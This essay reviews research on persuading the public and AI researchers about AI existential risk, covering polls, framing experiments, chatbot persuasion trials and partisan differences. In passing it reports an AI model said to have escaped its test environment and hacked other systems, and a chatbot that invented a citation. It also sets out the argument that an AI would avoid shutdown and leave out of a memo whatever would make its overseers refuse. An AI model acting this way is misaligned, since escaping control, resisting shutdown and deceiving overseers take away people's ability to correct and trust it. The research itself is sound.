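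Karpf and Häggström therefore agree that Anthropic is doing too little, although Karpf wants to take the decision away from the industry and Häggström wants the race to stop. The delays are modest evidence that the companies believe some of what they say, and weaker evidence that the danger is real, since sincere people can be wrong. The two evaluations GPT-6.1 Astra did badly on are better evidence of danger than anyone's motives, because they show how a model behaved. They bear directly on claim 3, but OpenAI ran them on its own model, and scoring worse than the previous version is far less serious than a takeover.

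## Does reading or hearing an argument change what people believe?

An argument for AI risk usually raises people's average concern or risk estimate a little, but most people's answers don't change. Hoes and Gilardi found a small effect of this kind from headlines, and it is probably real. But headlines are mostly claims that a danger exists, and a skeptic wants reasons. The studies that tested reasons tend to have weaker designs.

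### Four essays and a placebo

The blogger Scott Alexander was writing a persuasive essay about AI risk and wanted to know whether existing ones were already better. Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment* (2016) asked the blog's readers to read one of five essays, assigned by the last digit of their birth date, and answer questions about it. Four, including a draft by Alexander, argued that AI could be dangerous. The fifth, by the physicist Sean Carroll, was about whether people live in a simulation, and served as a placebo. Alexander removed the authors' names, and 67% of readers had no idea who had written theirs.

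Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* found that concern about AI risk, the main measure chosen in advance, rose by about half a point on a scale from 1 to 10. That is 6% of the scale's range, about the same proportion as the headlines' effect on a five-point scale. The four AI essays did significantly better than the placebo but did not differ significantly from one another. About two-thirds of the effect remained a month later.

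Alexander also asked about separate steps in the argument, again on a ten-point scale.

| How likely is it that... | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| people invent human-level AI before 2100? | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| it becomes superintelligent within 30 years? | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| it becomes superintelligent within one year? | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| a superintelligent AI turns hostile? | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| a hostile superintelligence defeats humans? | 6.8 | 7.1 |

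The essays emphasized different steps, and Alexander found little sign that each one mainly changed answers about the steps it emphasized. He suggested that people who became more worried in general may have raised their ratings for every step, though the data were too noisy to tell. If he is right, readers don't work through the argument claim by claim, and an essay defending claim 3 might do no more to persuade them of it than any other good essay. Agreeing with the steps didn't guarantee concern. Four people gave the maximum rating to human-level AI, to its turning hostile and to its winning, but rated their own concern at 1 or 2. One of the questions included the assumption that nobody would make a special effort to prevent the harm, so these people may have been less concerned because they expected that somebody would.

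The participants were volunteers who liked Alexander's blog, and 60% already knew the subject fairly well. Those who knew only a little became 0.8 points more concerned, which wasn't clearly different from the average. Because the placebo had nothing to do with AI, participants could guess what Alexander hoped to find. One commenter suspected that some had raised their ratings out of politeness, and wondered whether the result would hold up if "someone less beloved" ran the experiment. Alexander had given only about half the sample a first questionnaire, so that the rest would have no earlier number to raise, and both halves gave similar answers. This doesn't rule out politeness, because a reader can politely choose a high number without having given a lower one first.

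The one-month result is also less reliable because only 2,347 of the 3,627 participants came back. If people who disliked the subject were more likely to drop out, the effect would seem to last longer than it did. Dropout can't explain the original half-point change, since people gave both of those ratings on the same day.

### The AI Impacts polls

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls of the American public that AI Impacts ran in 2024, with about 570 participants, 500 of them in the largest poll. Each person estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was, and estimated the probability again.

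In the first poll, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 gave the same answer. Many of those who lowered theirs also said the argument was fairly compelling. AI Impacts eventually concluded that the counterarguments listed under each argument had caused the drop. For example, AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* responds to the argument that AI would dominate humanity as humans dominate other animals by pointing out that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but don't seem to have dominated them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose on average.

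A few counterarguments could reverse the result, which one commenter found embarrassing for humans but which isn't necessarily irrational. Someone who has vaguely heard that experts are worried might assume the experts have an overwhelming case, then lower their estimate on seeing a four-line argument with two objections. The same commenter suggested adding a reply to each counterargument, which would show whether people were responding to the objections or to the lack of an answer. The comparison is also between separate polls, and only 40 people took part in the first.

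In the largest poll, when people were given the arguments without counterarguments, 20% raised their estimates of the risk, 15% lowered them and 65% didn't change them. The average estimate rose by 1.3 percentage points from 24%, and the median starting estimate was 11%. If about 100 people raised their estimates and 75 lowered them, a gap that large would appear by chance roughly one time in fifteen even if the arguments had no effect. The poll is therefore weak evidence that the arguments had an effect, but fairly good evidence that any effect wasn't large.

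One of the eleven arguments was a sham. AI Impacts introduced it, like the others, as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but it claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. AI Impacts took this as evidence against the idea that the public can tell an argument from random noise. A commenter on the copy of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* at the forum LessWrong offered the simpler explanation that it was quite a good argument that AI would contribute to music. The changes in people's estimates of the risk fit the commenter's explanation better, since the sham ranked third from last at raising them. Asking people whether an argument is compelling seems a poor way to learn whether it changes their view of the risk.

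The argument from expert opinion did worst, which surprised AI Impacts because advocates use it so often. But its text gave 0.4% to 5% as examples of what the median expert believes, so a person who started at 24% and trusted the experts should have lowered their estimate. The result therefore can't show that people ignore experts. The same text might have raised the estimate of a skeptic who started at 0.1%.

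The arguments that raised estimates most were about human affairs getting out of hand:

- AI could give some people the power to bring about a future that everyone else would consider a catastrophe.
- It could help people develop other dangerous technologies and spread access to them.
- It could make events move too fast for anyone to control.

Arguments about AI as a rival species, or as an agent with bad goals, came next. This fits Quinnipiac's finding that more Americans worry about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) also found that existential risk was the weakest theme in a test of messages. But only about 45 people saw each argument in the largest poll. If a fifth of them raised their estimates, that would be nine people, and two or three different answers could have changed the ranking.

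### How much depends on the question?

AI Impacts collected the probabilities with a text box, a slider or a set of buttons showing ranges. People who used the slider changed their answers much more often, in both directions. This may have had little to do with the arguments. Someone who believes the risk is 30% will type "30" both times in a text box, but with a slider might stop at 28 and later at 33, and AI Impacts would count that as an increase. Errors like this tend to cancel out in the average, but they inflate the number of people who seem to have changed their minds.

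People changed buttons about as often as they changed numbers in the text box, which AI Impacts could not explain. Buttons should hide some changes, because each covered a range. One covered 5% to 25%, so a person who went from 8% to 20% would press the same button twice. Before anyone had read an argument, estimates were also substantially lower with buttons than with the text box. Nathan Young, who helped run the polls, thinks the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. The average also depends on how each range is converted to a single number. AI Impacts used roughly the geometric mean, which turns 5–25% into about 11%, while the midpoint would be 15%.

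The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect when it surveyed college graduates. When asked for a percentage, they gave a median probability of 2% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample some examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median was 1 in 30 million, or 600,000 times lower. The follow-up both changed the format and added examples, so it can't show which change mattered. Either way, most of these people probably had no definite number in mind before they were asked.

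The wording of a question can affect experts' answers too. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked each AI researcher one of three similar questions. The median answer was 5% for the probability that future AI advances would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. It was 10% when the question asked about the same outcome caused by human inability to control advanced AI. Losing control is only one way AI advances could cause this outcome, so the second figure should be no higher than the first. Mentioning a specific cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine.

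A controlled experiment can still measure persuasion, as long as both groups answer the same question in the same format. But the size of the effect depends on the format. A rise of 1.3 percentage points looks small to someone who starts at 24%, but it would multiply an estimate of 1 in 30 million by about 390,000.

### Live audiences

People at the Harvard event in March 2026 heard the argument discussed for about an hour. Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments gathered from colleagues, and the audience asked questions at the end. About 180 people came, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* analyzes the 89 whose answers from before and after the event could be matched.

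Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median's 20-point rise is misleading because people chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up by only one, from the 40–60% range to the next. Of the 89 people, 29 chose a higher range, 6 chose a lower one and 54 didn't change. The results varied with how much people said they had already known.

| Earlier familiarity | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
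|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers may have changed most because more of the argument was new to them. That would be reasonable, since someone who has already taken an argument into account shouldn't raise their estimate on hearing it again. But the survey asked about familiarity only after the event. People may have rated themselves as less familiar with the topic the more they had just learned, which could explain some of the pattern.

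The paper suggests that the experts took more notice of the counterarguments, such as Kestin's point that language models learn from human writing and may therefore be better at interpreting human values. But only two of the ten experts lowered their estimates, which is weak evidence for this. Randomly assigning readings, as *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* did, is a better way to find out how experts respond.

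The audience chose to attend an evening about a book with that title, and 93% of the 89 already agreed with the CAIS statement. Another 40 people filled in only the first survey, perhaps because some of them left unimpressed. The survey's anonymity gave people less reason to please the speaker, but there was no control group. Kestin and Soares, who wrote the paper, also appeared on stage at the event whose effect they were measuring. They acknowledge most of these limits, but an independent team should repeat the study.

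When skeptics had equal time, opinion moved slightly toward them. In June 2023, Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark debated LeCun and Mitchell in Canada's Munk Debates on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* reports that 67% of the audience agreed at the start. At that point, 92% said they could change their minds. By the end, the skeptics had gained 4% of the vote, according to Global Nerdy. That is close to no change. The electronic voting also failed at the end, so people may have had to vote by email, and some may not have bothered.

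Kestin also raised counterarguments, but Soares was there to answer them and had no opponent. In the first AI Impacts poll, nobody answered the counterarguments, and estimates fell. Whether people hear an objection may matter less than whether anyone answers it, though the three audiences differed too much to establish this.

### The "Doomsday" packet

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether reading descriptions of AI in human terms, as something that thinks and decides, changes what people believe about it. The researchers found little or no immediate effect. To check that reading could change people's answers at all, they gave another group a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms. This group had 97 participants after the researchers excluded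 people who did badly on a reading test.

These readers came to see AI's effect on society as less positive and became less confident that testing could make AI safe. Hou and colleagues measure the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a change with how well they fit no change. The factor was about 147,000 for the change in views on AI's effect on society and 37 for the change in views on safety testing, and both count as very strong evidence. Views on whether AI would replace human workers hardly changed.

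Hou and colleagues could not tell whether the packet of articles changed people's answers about loss of human control, such as whether people might become unable to turn off sufficiently advanced AI. Those answers matter most for the AI risk argument. The articles clearly made people gloomier about AI, but they may not have convinced anyone that it could escape control.

The finding on safety testing is also less secure than its Bayes factor suggests. To avoid repetition, the researchers asked different questions on that topic before and after the reading, and everyone got them in the same order. If the second set generally drew more pessimistic answers, confidence would appear to fall whatever people had read. Comparing the Doomsday readers with people who had read neutral explainers would have removed this problem, but the reported test only compares the Doomsday readers' change with zero.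 The question about AI's effect on society was the same both times, so that result is more secure.

### Does it help to answer a person's own objection?

A writer has to guess readers' objections, whereas a skeptic in a conversation can state them first. In the 2016 experiment, Lyle Cantor's essay described an AI that turns the world into paper clips. Cantor then supposed that the reader was thinking such a clever machine would realize its goal was stupid. One participant, who had grown up on science fiction, wasn't thinking that, felt patronized and stopped reading. Cantor answered that most readers probably do have that objection, so the passage might persuade them even if it irritated others.

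A chatbot can hold such conversations with thousands of people, but nobody seems to have published a controlled trial of one on AI risk. The closest thing is a chatbot built by advocates. Samin (2025), in *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, invited the public to try their objections on it. Users could rate its answers from 0 to 10, with 10 meaning it had completely changed their mind. These ratings can't show how many people it persuaded. Only some users left one, and they may have been the most impressed. Some gave a 0 because they already agreed, while several AI safety researchers, who presumably also already agreed, gave high ratings. There was also no control group, and no estimate of users' views on the risk before the conversation.

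One critic found that the chatbot had attributed a figure of 69% and a quotation to a paper that contained neither, and had given links that did not work. Samin replied that such errors were rare because most conversations were about arguments, and that the chatbot had admitted in the same exchange that surveys do not show that most researchers expect doom.

Research on conspiracy theories offers better evidence, though only by analogy. In the original study, 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and discussed it with a chatbot that argued against it (summarized in Science Media Centre's *Using chatbots to reduce conspiracy beliefs*). Their belief fell by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. *Just the Facts* then varied the conversation in two experiments, where participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 and started at about 80.

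| What participants got | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| A warning that the AI would try to change their mind | 9.1 |
| A conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| An AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| An AI told to use no evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment** | |
| Standard conversation | 14.6 |
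| One message written for that person | 11.8 |
| A conversation about something unrelated | 1.4 |

If the same held for AI risk, advocates could admit that they were trying to persuade people without becoming much less persuasive. But the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, so it may have missed a smaller reduction in persuasiveness. The back-and-forth also seems to matter less than one might expect, since the single message had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation.

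That message still responded to the reasons each person had given. The experiment didn't test a general message that was the same for everyone, so it can't show how much the personal reply contributed. Research on political views suggests that personalization may contribute little. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which customized messages and long conversations did no better than a single basic argument.

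Skeptics about AI risk also differ from conspiracy believers in ways that could weaken the effect. Many popular conspiracy theories make claims about past events, and a chatbot can cite records that contradict them. The claim that people will always be able to switch off a dangerous AI is a prediction, and informed people disagree about it. But a conversation at least lets a skeptic with several reasons for doubt raise them one after another.

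An experiment on AI risk could copy the design of *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), which studied theories about an assassination attempt. It randomly assigned half of its participants to a conversation about the theories, a quarter to fixed written information and a quarter to a debate with a chatbot about whether cats or dogs make better pets. For AI risk, skeptics would first state their objection and estimate the risk. Some would then discuss the objection with a chatbot, some would read a good general essay and the rest would talk about pets. Asking all of them again a month later would show whether a personal answer changes minds more than an essay does, and whether the difference lasts.

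Even a large effect wouldn't show that the argument was right. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them a chatbot that argued for or against it. The chatbots that argued for the theories were effective at persuading people to believe them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the techniques that make chatbots more persuasive also make them less accurate. It also questions whether people would choose to have such long, fact-filled conversations outside a study. When someone asked Samin whether his method would work just as well for false beliefs, such as the dangers of vaccines, he answered that it depended on being right. Yet he also kept the chatbot's instructions private, in case someone altered them to argue for anything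 they liked. A trial could test his answer by adding a chatbot that argued the skeptics' case. If it lowered risk estimates as much as the chatbot arguing that AI is risky raised them, these changes wouldn't show which side was right.

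## Which framing works best: extinction, fear, hope or everyday harm?

An article or speech can't answer each person's objection, so its writer has to choose which aspect of the subject to lead with, such as extinction, jobs or children. This choice is called framing. Frightening messages about catastrophe seem to be best at raising people's estimates of the risk, while messages about everyday harm do better when researchers ask people what would make them act. Advocates who argue about framing often treat these two results as the same.

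### Fear, hope or both

For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, a student who goes by Johanna on the EA Forum randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read a different article about AI risk, and the fourth was a control group. All three articles explained that future AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control. The fear article covered only the risks, the hope article emphasized promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope. Participants then rated the risk from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high).

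The fear article raised the ratings most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. In the control group, 2% chose the top rating, compared with 9% of those who read the fear article. If the groups were equal in size, that is about 27 people instead of 6, far more than chance would produce. The share who chose the lowest rating was a third of the control group's.

Other outcomes had different winners.

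| Outcome | Most effective article | What seemed to drive it |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the risk | Fear | Fear, partly offset by lower credibility |
| Support for a federal AI regulator | Hope, but not significantly ahead | Belief that regulation would work, credibility and also fear |
| Support for a six-month pause | Fear | Fear raised support and hope lowered it |
| Intention to read or talk about the risks | Fear and hope, both with small effects | Either emotion |

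The last column comes from mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Here the article affects how afraid readers feel and how credible they find it, and each of these affects their rating of the risk. Suppose the fear article makes readers 2 points more afraid than the hope article does, and each point of fear adds 0.4 to the rating. Suppose readers also find it 0.5 points less credible, and each point of credibility adds 0.4. With these invented figures, the fear article's advantage is:

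(2 × 0.4) + (−0.5 × 0.4) = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6

Fear raises readers' ratings, but the loss of credibility cancels a quarter of that increase. Johanna found the same pattern in the real data, so the frightening article might have raised ratings further if readers had trusted it more.

Mediation results are weaker evidence than the comparison between groups, because people were randomly assigned an article but not a reaction to it. Someone who already thought the risk was high may have felt more afraid for that reason, and someone who thought it was tiny may have called the article unbelievable. The articles also differed in content, and a reader who learns that researchers are making progress on safety has a good reason to give a lower rating, whatever their mood. A commenter pointed out that, with only one article for each emotion, some other difference between the articles could explain the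 results. Johanna asks readers to be cautious because the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

### An early test of news and video

In *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public* (2023), Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of such risks, tested real news articles and videos. She ran ten surveys of 50 people each. Before and after seeing the article or video, participants ranked the events they thought might cause human extinction in the next century and estimated the percentage chance that AI would.

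Georgiadis counted people as more aware if they ranked AI higher or mentioned it for the first time after reading an article or watching a video. Between 26% and 64% of participants became more aware by this measure, depending on the item, with an average of 40%. Participants' average estimate of the probability of extinction from AI rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised the estimate by about 4.8 points more than articles did.

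"Awareness" is a confusing name for these measures, because a skeptic can know the AI risk argument well and still leave AI off the list. The 40% figure also counts everyone who moved AI up without subtracting those who moved it down, so random changes would inflate it. The average probability doesn't have this problem, but without a control group the study can't rule out demand effects, where participants give the answers they think researchers want. Length may explain some of the differences between items, since one commenter noticed that longer ones seemed to have larger effects.

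The study did not survey participants again. Georgiadis cited earlier research in which about half of such effects lasted. The Observatory measured the general public's awareness twice in 2023. In a comment on Johanna's post, a member of the group said awareness rose from 7% early in the year to 12% by the middle. That increase followed months of news about ChatGPT and the open letters, and it can't show whether the people in the ten surveys kept their new estimates.

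### Eighteen messages on six themes

The best-known comparison of extinction with everyday harms comes from the Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion on AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* describes a test on October 20 and 21, 2025, with 1,063 Americans. The researchers wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

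They used best-worst scaling, also called MaxDiff. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages chosen at random, and the person picked the strongest and the weakest. The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. Each message therefore appeared about 3,500 times (1,063 × 15 × 4 ÷ 18 = 3,543). A simple score for a message is:

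score = (times chosen best − times chosen worst) ÷ times shown

If people chose a message as best 1,200 times and as worst 600 times, its score would be (1,200 − 600) ÷ 3,543, or about 0.17. If people chose at random, every message would score near 0.

This method works well for ranking. On an ordinary scale from 1 to 5, many people would give every message a 4, but here they have to choose. But the scores are only relative. Every question produces one "best" and one "worst", so the scores of all 18 messages must average zero. One message would have come last whether all of them had led people to sign petitions or none had.

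Of the messages on six topics, those about jobs came first and those about children second. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last. The ranking varied somewhat between groups. People aged 18 to 24 put existential risk fourth, while Trump voters and the oldest participants responded most to the messages about weapons. The messages about children got the most consistent scores.

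Each theme had only three messages, so a single bad one could lower its average a lot. A message about an AI therapist that left someone doubting what was real pulled down the average for mental health, where the other two messages averaged about zero. Different wording might also have helped existential risk, but it probably still wouldn't have beaten jobs, since it ranked low in most groups.

The test measured which message people thought would make them act. They gave no risk estimate before or after, so the test can't show that the jobs messages changed anyone's beliefs or that the extinction messages didn't. People are also unreliable judges of their own future behavior. People in Seismic's focus groups cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the threat to political action, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain.

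A British experiment by the research group Social Change Lab came closer to measuring action. Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk* describes the plan to show people different AI harms and see whether they would sign a petition or join a campaign group. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology entrepreneur, reports that the trial took place in March 2026 with 3,467 adults. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, jobs 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. More than a quarter signed a real petition for AI regulation, though this figure doesn't show which harms led them to sign.

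Extinction came last in both countries, which makes that result more credible. The top of the ranking is less consistent: jobs did much worse in Britain, and the top-ranked harm there was not among Seismic's six themes.

### Why would extinction come last?

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* offers three psychological explanations: people avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they don't respond to dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The message test did not examine any of these explanations. The paper acknowledges that they are "inferential", borrowed from research on other subjects.

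The explanation based on death relies on terror management theory, the idea that reminders of death make people defend their existing worldview and dismiss the message. The paper's own results are hard to reconcile with this, because two subjects that involve death held people's attention or persuaded them. In the focus groups, people talking about children kept returning to teenagers who had killed themselves after using chatbots, and messages about weapons of mass destruction also did better than those about existential risk. In the Oxford experiment, the most frightening article made people less likely to call the risk extremely low, whereas a strong defensive reaction should have made them more likely to. Readers also found that article less credible, which might be a mild version of that reaction, or they may simply have thought it was one-sided.

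People tend to underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year and 512-fold in three. Someone who saw the first year's gain and expected the same gain every year would predict only 22-fold growth over the three years. This could help explain why so many people think dangerous AI is far off, but to test this, researchers would have to correct the mistake and see whether people's risk estimates rose.

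The closest experiment, from March 2024, was about jobs. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes how the political scientists Menon and Zhang told people that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a control group no date. People given the 2026 date were not significantly more alarmed than those given the later dates. The experiment tested dates rather than growth curves, and job loss rather than extinction. Still, the result suggests that correcting people's sense of timing may not do much by itself. It is also some evidence against the view that everyday harms move people because they seem immediate.

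The lack of personal reference has the best support, though that support is indirect. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one of several stories about harm from AI. All the stories increased concern, but those about identifiable victims increased it more than those about statistics. In a mediation analysis, vividness explained the difference. The victims were strangers, so readers did not need a personal connection to respond.

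If vividness is what matters, writers could make loss of control more persuasive by describing it vividly, without switching to another risk. Noah Wilson tested four short texts on 100 people. A story about people gradually losing control did best, and an explanation of literal goals and instrumental convergence did worst. However, only 25 people read each text, and differences this large could easily arise by chance (*p* = 0.18). Participants also reported their own change in concern, and a fifth of them were Wilson's friends and family.

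### Does concern about jobs carry over to loss of control?

Supporters of everyday-harm messages say that politicians respond to organized voters and few voters organize around extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues that laws prompted by smaller harms can later help with larger ones. For example, a legislature worried about chatbots and teenage suicide might require safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. A regulator could later apply the same requirements to a model that might escape control.

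*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives a British precedent. After the death of the teenager Molly Russell, public attention moved from harmful posts to the design of the platforms that promoted them. Parliament later passed the Online Safety Act, which ministers have since extended several times. The essay also compares the campaign group PauseAI's largest protest, which drew about 300 people in London, with a petition against a data center in a small Pennsylvania town, which collected more than 1,800 signatures. The comparison is unfair to PauseAI because signing a petition is much easier than attending a march, and because the residents could hope to stop a single building.

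The objection is that someone worried about jobs hasn't accepted the AI risk argument. They may think AI will be extremely capable, which is claim 1, and still believe that people will always control it. Their preferred policies might be retraining, a tax on automation or a ban on local data centers, none of which would make a powerful system safer. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* concedes that campaigns could stall at symbolic bans or age limits for chatbots. One commenter on the essay, for example, thinks extinction risk is "massively overblown" and would join a movement about visible harms, but never one concerned only with extinction.

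How much the framing matters depends on the policy. In July 2026 focus groups, people supported six proposals whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). The proposals included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch", all of which are relevant to loss of control. People can apparently support such policies without believing the argument behind them.

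Some evidence also suggests that people with a local grievance will accept broader rules instead. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that 57% preferred banning local data centers to allowing them without AI rules. Support for the ban fell to 38% when the alternative was a data center whose AI systems had to meet safety standards and whose operators had to protect jobs. The question combined several safeguards, so voters may have cared more about the job protections than about extreme risks.

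Support for policies that demand a larger sacrifice may depend more on belief. In the Oxford experiment, support for a pause rose with fear, and someone worried only about how chatbots affect children probably has little reason to want to halt the training of every large model. Advocates of safety testing can therefore probably begin with everyday harms, but advocates of a pause may eventually have to persuade people that AI could escape control. There is less reason to worry that talk of extinction will reduce concern about present harms, since experiments have found little sign of this.

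Nobody seems to have published a direct test. In one, researchers would randomly assign people to messages about jobs, children or loss of control. Weeks later, they would ask everyone for a risk estimate and their views on several policies, including some that would help only with jobs.

### Does the messenger matter?

The Engagious focus groups used dial tests, in which people turn a dial to show their reaction to a message as they hear it. There were separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The argument in the July script was that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

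In August, Engagious replaced the executives with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, and the new script did much better. This doesn't show how much the executives had hurt the first script, because Engagious also added an open admission that the subject sounded like science fiction and replaced a weak claim that AI makes people dumber with a more popular one that it is dehumanizing. Focus groups are too small to show how common a reaction is among voters.

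Georgiadis found that people trusted mainstream news organizations more than YouTube channels. A CNN segment featuring Stephen Hawking seemed especially effective. One commenter on the Existential Risk Observatory's summary attributed this to Hawking's reputation, while another credited James Barrat, a smooth speaker in the same segment. To settle such questions, researchers would have to randomly assign people to hear the same words from different speakers.

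Advocates have started recruiting new messengers without waiting for that research. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes an event in Berkeley where people who normally make videos about romance novels, climate change or technology tips learned how to cover rogue AI. In *Messages, frames and messengers*, Ben, who works in communications for nonprofits, proposes training doctors, scientists and religious leaders to speak to skeptical adults, as the charity Climate Outreach has done for climate change. He found no organization doing this for AI risk, and he expects modest effects even if someone starts one.

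### Do Democrats and Republicans respond differently?

Democrats and Republicans give similar answers to many questions about AI. In a July 2026 survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison, 85.2% of Democrats and 84.2% of Republicans considered AI at least somewhat risky for society. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found widespread pessimism about AI's effect on jobs, but the issue has not become strongly polarizing.

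The gaps are larger when pollsters ask about particular harms and policies. The last row of this table comes from ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse* and covers employed adults. All the other rows come from the AI Policy Institute.

| Statement or policy | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| The most powerful AI needs a guaranteed off switch | 88% | 83% |
| The risk of losing control is serious and Congress should see that someone addresses it | 87% | 82% |
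| Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show control | 84% | 83% |
| Export controls on AI | 61% | 72% |
| National-security testing of the most capable models | 56% | 65% |
| Worried about losing a job or hours because of AI | 50% | 32% |

Jobs, the most successful theme in Seismic's test, produced the widest partisan gap here. The gaps aren't strictly comparable, because the jobs question was about personal worry and the others were about policy. Still, a campaign about jobs might appeal more to one party than its organizers expect.

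The high figures for loss of control don't mean that more than 80% of each party accepts the AI risk argument. A person can agree that a dangerous machine should have an off switch without believing that AI is likely to become dangerous. The statement about Congress combines a claim about the risk with a demand for action, and a person might agree because of either. When YouGov asked whether AI might end humanity, without mentioning policy, liberals and conservatives differed by 17 points.

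Wording can also create apparent majorities for everyday-harm messages. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 people about AI, including its effect on jobs. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) objects that the survey made people choose between helping workers at the expense of technology companies' profits and helping the companies even if they eliminated jobs. A person who thought both could benefit had no suitable answer. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* reports 80% support for a statement that promised human control, protection for children, privacy and corporate accountability, against 10% for one that favored fast progress and light rules. Almost three-quarters of Trump voters chose the first statement, but the result doesn't show which of its promises attracted them.

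Security seems the most promising theme for conservatives. Republicans in the AI Policy Institute poll were more likely than Democrats to support export controls and national-security testing, and Trump voters in Seismic's test responded to messages about weapons. Conservatives in the Engagious groups worried more than liberals about China getting advanced chips. A message about China could backfire, because people who fear that China will win an AI race have a reason to want American companies to move faster. Some of the conservative men in those groups did object that American rules wouldn't restrain China, though most of them supported a binding international agreement.

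## What do AI researchers object to, and what changes their minds?

Researchers who reject the AI risk argument often expect engineers to fix misalignment as a normal part of building AI. Few dismiss the subject altogether, and many who think the danger is overstated still want their colleagues to be concerned about it. There is less evidence about what changes their minds, because most studies only recorded researchers' opinions.

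### What 97 researchers said in 2022

The fullest record of AI researchers' objections predates ChatGPT. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates chose 92 at random from people who had submitted papers to two major machine learning conferences. The other five came from recommendations.

Gates put two arguments to the researchers, using an imaginary AI chief executive. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. For example, a company might tell the AI to maximize profit without exploiting anyone, but nobody knows how to express an instruction like that in mathematics. The second was that such a system would have an incentive to avoid being shut off or limited. If people had to approve its plans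 from a one-page memo, it might leave out whatever would make them say no.

| Argument | Called it valid at some point | Never called it valid | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will not pursue exactly what designers intended | 55 | 40 | 2 |
| AI will have an incentive to avoid shutdown | 55 | 36 | 6 |

These figures overstate how many people were convinced. Fifty-eight people called the first argument invalid at some point in the conversation. Only 40 never called it valid, so at least 18 gave both answers.

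The people who disputed the first argument had several common reasons:

- Developers will solve the problem in the normal course of their work.
- Humans have bad or conflicting goals too, and society copes.
- Developers will test AI systems and catch failures before release.
- Nobody will give an AI an objective that leads to this.
- AI can be safe enough without being perfectly aligned.

The researchers mostly objected to the second argument by saying that designers would choose a better objective, or that people or other AI systems would supervise the machine. Seventeen researchers said misuse was a bigger problem, and 11 thought other large-scale risks were more dangerous. Gates didn't ask everyone about those comparisons, so more researchers may hold these views.

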